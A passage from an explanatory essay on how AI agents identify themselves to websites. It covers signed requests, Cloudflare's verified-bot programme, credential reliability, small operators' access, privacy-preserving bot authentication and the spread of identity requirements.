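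A credential that revealed its holder under a court order would go further, but it could also expose the activists whom DiResta wants to protect. Identifying the holder also wouldn't settle who is liable. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no country has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

Renting also shifts the blame, because if Mallory's agent attacks someone while using backing he rented from Alice, the attack would be traced to her, just as it would if she had sold him the secret in her Fiat-Shamir passport.

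The backing is also only as reliable as its issuer. DiResta cites leaked audio from 2025 in which the founder of Humanity Protocol, another provider, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human.

### Agents that don't sign

Mallory has no reason to sign his requests under a name that sites could block. The IETF group's charter excludes techniques for telling unsigned bots from people. Some honest agents will also go undetected. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, notes that agents working inside a customer's own browser or app may look exactly like the customer.

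Agents benefit from signing their requests only if websites treat them better for it, and sometimes websites may treat them worse. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots and opened a trial that lets sites charge AI crawlers for pages. A crawler that identifies itself may therefore be charged for pages it could read for free by passing for a person.

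Meunier and Major write that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. That is correct, but a site flooded with unsigned bots will probably test its unsigned visitors anyway, including people. So signed agents don't free people from having to prove they are human, and a site that tests people will have to use something like the CAPTCHAs that paid services now solve every time. Signatures do stop Mallory from getting special treatment by copying a trusted crawler's name, as long as the site requires a signature from anyone using that name.

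Loosemore suggests limiting what any visitor can do, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything important, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures work whether a person or an undeclared agent is in control. They suit purchases and bank transfers better than online polls, where the harm comes from the number of participants rather than from any one action.

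### Who decides which bots are welcome

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no earlier relationship. But Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified. Because so many sites use Cloudflare's network, its list of operators could matter more than the open standard.

Anyone can publish a key, but a new address has no reputation, and a busy site owner may admit only names they recognise. This would shut out small operators, such as a volunteer who archives web pages. Someone who runs their own agent also has a privacy problem, because sites could use its key to track them. The August draft prohibited keys tied to one individual, while the adopted version only warns of the danger. That person may be safest using a large company's agent.

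The charter tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to consider the effects on the web's openness, but a standard can't force site owners to accept requests from agents they don't know. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a coalition of unnamed members is now taking agent identity to the IETF, so it is hard to tell whether small operators have any say in it.

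### Reading without a name

When Alice reads websites through a large company's agent, the sites can identify the company but not her. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as a problem, since a site can't tell a troublesome user from the millions of others who share the agent. Alice gains privacy from the sites, although the company can see what she asks for.

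Rijo reports that a site can now use a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for an account, to act against one account behind a shared agent. This is fairer than blocking everyone who uses the agent. But if an account had the same code at every site, the code would create the tracking problem that Porcelli sees in PACT.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. This would give agents something like the anonymous tokens that Privacy Pass provides for people. Rescorla was one of the engineers who had questioned the Web Bot Auth group's early drafts.

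DiResta wants much of the internet to stay open to anonymous and unverified visitors, but she describes how identity requirements tend to spread. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to track pension contributions, and the cards stated that they were not for identification. The tax service adopted the numbers in 1962, and banks had to collect them from 1970.

In a survey she ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of Americans said they would use a credential for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would use one for social media. That reluctance may fade if sites start to require credentials. DiResta notes that people often adopt digital IDs because life becomes difficult without them.
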